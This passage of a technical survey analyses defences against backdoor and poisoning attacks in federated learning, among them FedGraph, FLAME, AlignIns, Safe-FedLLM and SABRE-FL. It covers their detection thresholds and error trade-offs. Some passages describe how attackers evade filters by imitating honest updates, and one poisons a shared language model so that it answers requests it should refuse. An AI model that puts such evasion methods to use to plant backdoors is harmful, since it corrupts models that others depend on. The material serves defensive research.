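FedGraph assumes that malicious updates resemble one another more than honest ones do, because attackers share a goal while honest clients have different data. Filters such as FLAME assume roughly the opposite and accept a large group of similar updates. In the FedGraph tests, FLAME rejected 40–61% of honest updates and only 8–31% of malicious ones, which is worse than rejecting clients at random. In *FedSurrogate*'s image tests, however, FLAME caught almost every attacker and rejected about 32% of honest clients.

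FedGraph's assumption that similar updates are suspicious is no safer in general. FoolsGold makes the same assumption, and in the *FedSurrogate* tests it caught at least 97% of attackers on handwritten digits but 29–35% on images of clothing.

A lone attacker has no other attacker to resemble, so if the honest clients have no links either, its description is identical to theirs. With one attacker among ten clients, FedGraph caught it 30–40% of the time and rejected 8–14% of honest updates. Chen, Xu and colleagues argue that a lone attacker achieves little, and without any defence the backdoor worked only about 10% of the time on average. But detection also failed in one case with three attackers, where FedGraph caught 17% of the Sleeper attackers and the backdoor worked 34% of the time, compared with 31% under plain averaging.

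Honest clients with nearly identical data can cause the reverse error, in which the server rejects honest updates. Suppose three of ten honest clients are branches of one company, and their updates are as similar as those of colluding attackers. The three branches link to one another and the other seven clients have no links, so the server rejects the three even though nobody is attacking. Raising the threshold helps only if it exceeds the similarity between the branches' updates.

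FedGraph did worst on the most uneven data. At α = 0.1 it caught 85% of attackers and rejected 5% of honest clients, compared with 98% and 1% at α = 10. If the assumption held fully, more uneven data should have helped, because honest updates would be more spread out. One possible reason it didn't is that the attackers' data were also more uneven, which made their updates less alike.

### Filtering radii in AlignIns

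AlignIns uses a more conventional threshold. Xu, Zhang and Hu, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025), give each update two scores. One is its cosine similarity to the shared model. The other takes the 30% of weights that the update changes most, and measures how often the direction of change agrees with that of most clients. The server converts each score x into

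(x − median)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of that score in the round. It rejects an update if either result is further from zero than a set radius, so an update can be too typical as well as too unusual. Finally, it shortens any accepted update that is longer than the median.

According to Xu and colleagues, the radii control the trade-off between robustness and main-task accuracy, and should be small when robustness is the priority. The table shows their results on uneven CIFAR-10 data for an ordinary backdoor and for a stealthier one that limits how far the malicious model moves. "Correct" is the share of triggered images that the model still classified correctly.

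| Both radii | Ordinary backdoor succeeds | Correct | Stealthier backdoor succeeds | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 76.4% | 3.3% | 79.4% |
| 1.0 | 1.7% | 81.3% | 2.3% | 81.2% |
| 2.0 | 57.5% | 37.5% | 81.3% | 17.7% |

Tightening the radii from 1.0 to 0.5 lowered the ordinary backdoor's success rate by about one percentage point, but accuracy on triggered images also fell by five points. The backdoor succeeded less often, so it cannot have caused the extra mistakes. Xu and colleagues suggest that the stricter filter discarded some honest updates. The table supports this explanation but does not prove it, because they do not report rejection rates or main-task accuracy for each radius. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the backdoors succeeded less than 1% of the time at all three settings.

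If nobody attacks and the two scores are independent and normally distributed, a rough calculation shows that radii of 2.0 reject 9% of honest clients, radii of 1.0 reject 53%, and radii of 0.5 reject 85%. In the *FedSurrogate* tests on CIFAR-10, AlignIns rejected 40–42% of honest clients and caught only about a third of the attackers, far fewer than one would expect from the low backdoor success reported in its original paper.

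In another result, a stricter filter gave less protection. With both radii at 1.0, the stealthier backdoor worked 2.3% of the time. When Xu and colleagues reduced only the radius for cosine similarity to 0.5, it worked 63.6% of the time. The stricter setting cannot let through more attackers in any one round, but it may reject so many honest clients that the remaining attackers gain influence. For example, one attacker accepted alongside ten honest clients supplies 9% of the average, but alongside three it supplies 25%. The result may also come from an unlucky run, since the paper gives only one figure per setting.

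### Moving to a better curve

Each threshold on a fixed score gives the filter a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate. Plotting these pairs produces a trade-off curve, called an ROC curve, and changing the threshold moves the filter along it. If the server measures something different, for example by combining two signals, the filter has a different curve and may catch more attackers while rejecting the same share of honest clients.

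A defence can sometimes catch every attacker without excluding any honest client. *FedFG* (2026) reports that under two untargeted attacks, the lowest malicious score stayed above the highest honest score throughout training, so any threshold in the gap between them would achieve this. The gap was narrower for the subtler attack.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) changed the features but kept the classifier and its threshold the same. The attackers train on harmful conversations, without planting a trigger, so that the shared language model answers requests it should refuse. Before training starts, the server fits a linear classifier to labelled examples of honest and malicious adapter updates. The classifier uses only the changes in the model's first layer, rescaled to length 1.

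One version applies the classifier to clients' updates after each local training step. These updates drift as the shared model changes, so the classifier becomes less reliable. In another version, each client also trains a "shadow" adapter that is left out of the average. This adapter starts from the same point every round, so its updates stay comparable across rounds.

In one test with 30% of clients malicious, the ordinary version caught 98% of malicious steps and wrongly flagged 4.75% of honest ones. The shadow version caught all the malicious steps and flagged no honest ones. No other threshold on the ordinary scores could have matched this, because a threshold loose enough to stop flagging honest steps would catch at most 98% of malicious ones. The shadow version did almost as well in all 16 combinations of data and attacker share, flagging at most 0.57% of honest steps.

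A third version checked only each client's final update. It caught every attacker in all 16 combinations but flagged between 2.5% and 17% of honest clients. This comparison is less decisive, because a looser threshold might have flagged fewer honest clients while still catching every attacker.

These results probably overstate how well the classifier would work in practice. In each test the honest clients drew on one collection of chats, so none had very unusual data. The classifier needs examples of the attack in advance, and Tao and colleagues note that it may transfer poorly to another base model. The clients also train the shadow adapters themselves, so an attacker could train its shadow on clean data and its real adapter on harmful data. The tests do not cover this case.

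### Removing a fixed number of clients

Some servers rank the clients and remove a fixed number of them. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The clients leave CLIP unchanged and train only a short prompt, a few vectors placed before each class name in the model's input. They also send the server CLIP's internal representations of their training images. A detector, trained beforehand on a separate dataset, flags images whose representations show traces of a trigger. In each round, the server removes the m clients with the most flagged images, where m is the assumed number of attackers.

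If there are n clients and only a of them are malicious, the server must lose at least m − a honest clients. Its false-positive rate is therefore at least

(m − a)/(n − a).

The table applies this to 20 clients when the server always removes five.

| Attackers present | Honest clients lost, at least | False-positive rate, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 12% |
| 1 | 4 | 21% |
| 0 | 5 | 25% |

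These minimums apply even if the detector ranks every attacker first, so a better detector cannot lower them. If there are seven attackers, at least two get through.

Knowing the average share of attackers does not solve this. If a quarter of a very large pool is malicious and the server draws 20 clients at random, only about one round in five contains exactly five attackers. If the server removes five clients every round, then even with a perfect ranking it discards an average of about 0.8 honest clients per round and lets through the same number of attackers.

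Khan, Chandio and Anwar tested the effects of removing honest clients and of missing attackers. Removing two honest clients instead of one, along with the attackers, lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on images of aircraft and 1.0 point on textures, and changed it by at most 0.2 points on three other datasets. Missing attackers did more visible harm. On textures, the backdoor worked on 11% of triggered images with one missed attacker and 26% with four, while accuracy fell from 62.2% to 60.5%. The two tests seem to have used different numbers of clients, so the comparison is only rough.

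Uneven data also weakened the ranking. On aircraft images at α = 0.9, SABRE-FL cut the backdoor's success rate from 87% to 0.1%. At α = 0.1, the success rate was 81% without the defence and 90% with it. The server still removed its quota of clients, but it apparently often removed the wrong ones.

### Attackers who imitate honest clients

A trade-off curve describes a filter's performance against a particular attack, and attackers can worsen the trade-off by moving their scores towards the honest range. In the example from the start, with honest scores centred on 0 and malicious ones on 2, a threshold that catches 84% of attackers rejects 16% of honest clients. If the attackers lower their average score to 1, catching 84% of them requires rejecting 50% of honest clients.

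Attackers who imitate honest updates usually weaken their attack. In the FedGraph experiments, when attackers cut the poisoned share of their data from 80% to 20%, the share of attackers caught fell from 94% to 86.5% and the share of honest clients rejected rose from 3% to 5.3%, averaged over the five attacks. But the backdoor's success rate under plain averaging also fell, from 75% to 28%. GeminiGuard's tests against an attacker who tried to satisfy both of its checks also support this conclusion.

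Attackers can also be detected because they imitate honest clients too closely. One attack on AlignIns changed every weight in the same direction as most clients did. Honest clients never agree with the majority so completely, so AlignIns detected the attackers by their perfect score, and the backdoor worked on 1.8% of triggered CIFAR-10 images.

### Choosing an operating point

The server still has to choose a point on whatever curve it has. Let a be the expected number of attackers and h the number of honest clients. If each missed attacker does harm M and each lost honest client costs H, the expected cost of a threshold is

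a · M · (1 − true-positive rate) + h · H · (false-positive rate).

The table uses the same example of 100 clients and assumes that missing an attacker does five times as much harm as losing an honest client.

| Reject scores above | Cost with 20 attackers | Cost with 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.2 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 51.8 | **7.2** |
| 1 | **28.6** | 17.1 |
| 0 | 42.3 | 49.2 |

The best of the four thresholds is 1 when there are 20 attackers, but a looser 2 when there are two. With two attackers, a threshold of 1 would catch about 0.7 more attackers on average than a threshold of 2 but reject another 13 honest clients. About 90% of the clients it rejected would be honest.

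Greater harm per attacker can offset a lower share of attackers. If each missed attacker did 50 times as much harm as losing an honest client, the best threshold with two attackers would again be 1. That ratio may be realistic for a backdoor that one or two clients can plant, but the formula assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of attackers missed, which would not be true in that case.

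Researchers make such choices even when they do not state how serious they consider each kind of error. *FedSurrogate* set its threshold at 0.4, the loosest setting that still caught the most attackers. At 0.5 it caught fewer but scored slightly better on a combined measure of both errors (0.924 compared with 0.915). Choosing 0.4 in effect gives missed attackers more weight than the combined measure does.

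That test had 20% attackers, and the FedGraph threshold test had 40%. Thresholds tuned with that many attackers will tend to be too strict where attackers are rarer, unless each attacker does much more harm.

Excluding an honest client does the most harm when the exclusion is permanent, so Abed and colleagues reserve permanent removal for provable misconduct, such as copying another client's update exactly. A server that suspends clients only temporarily in all other cases can set a stricter threshold in each round, provided it does not keep suspending the same honest clients.
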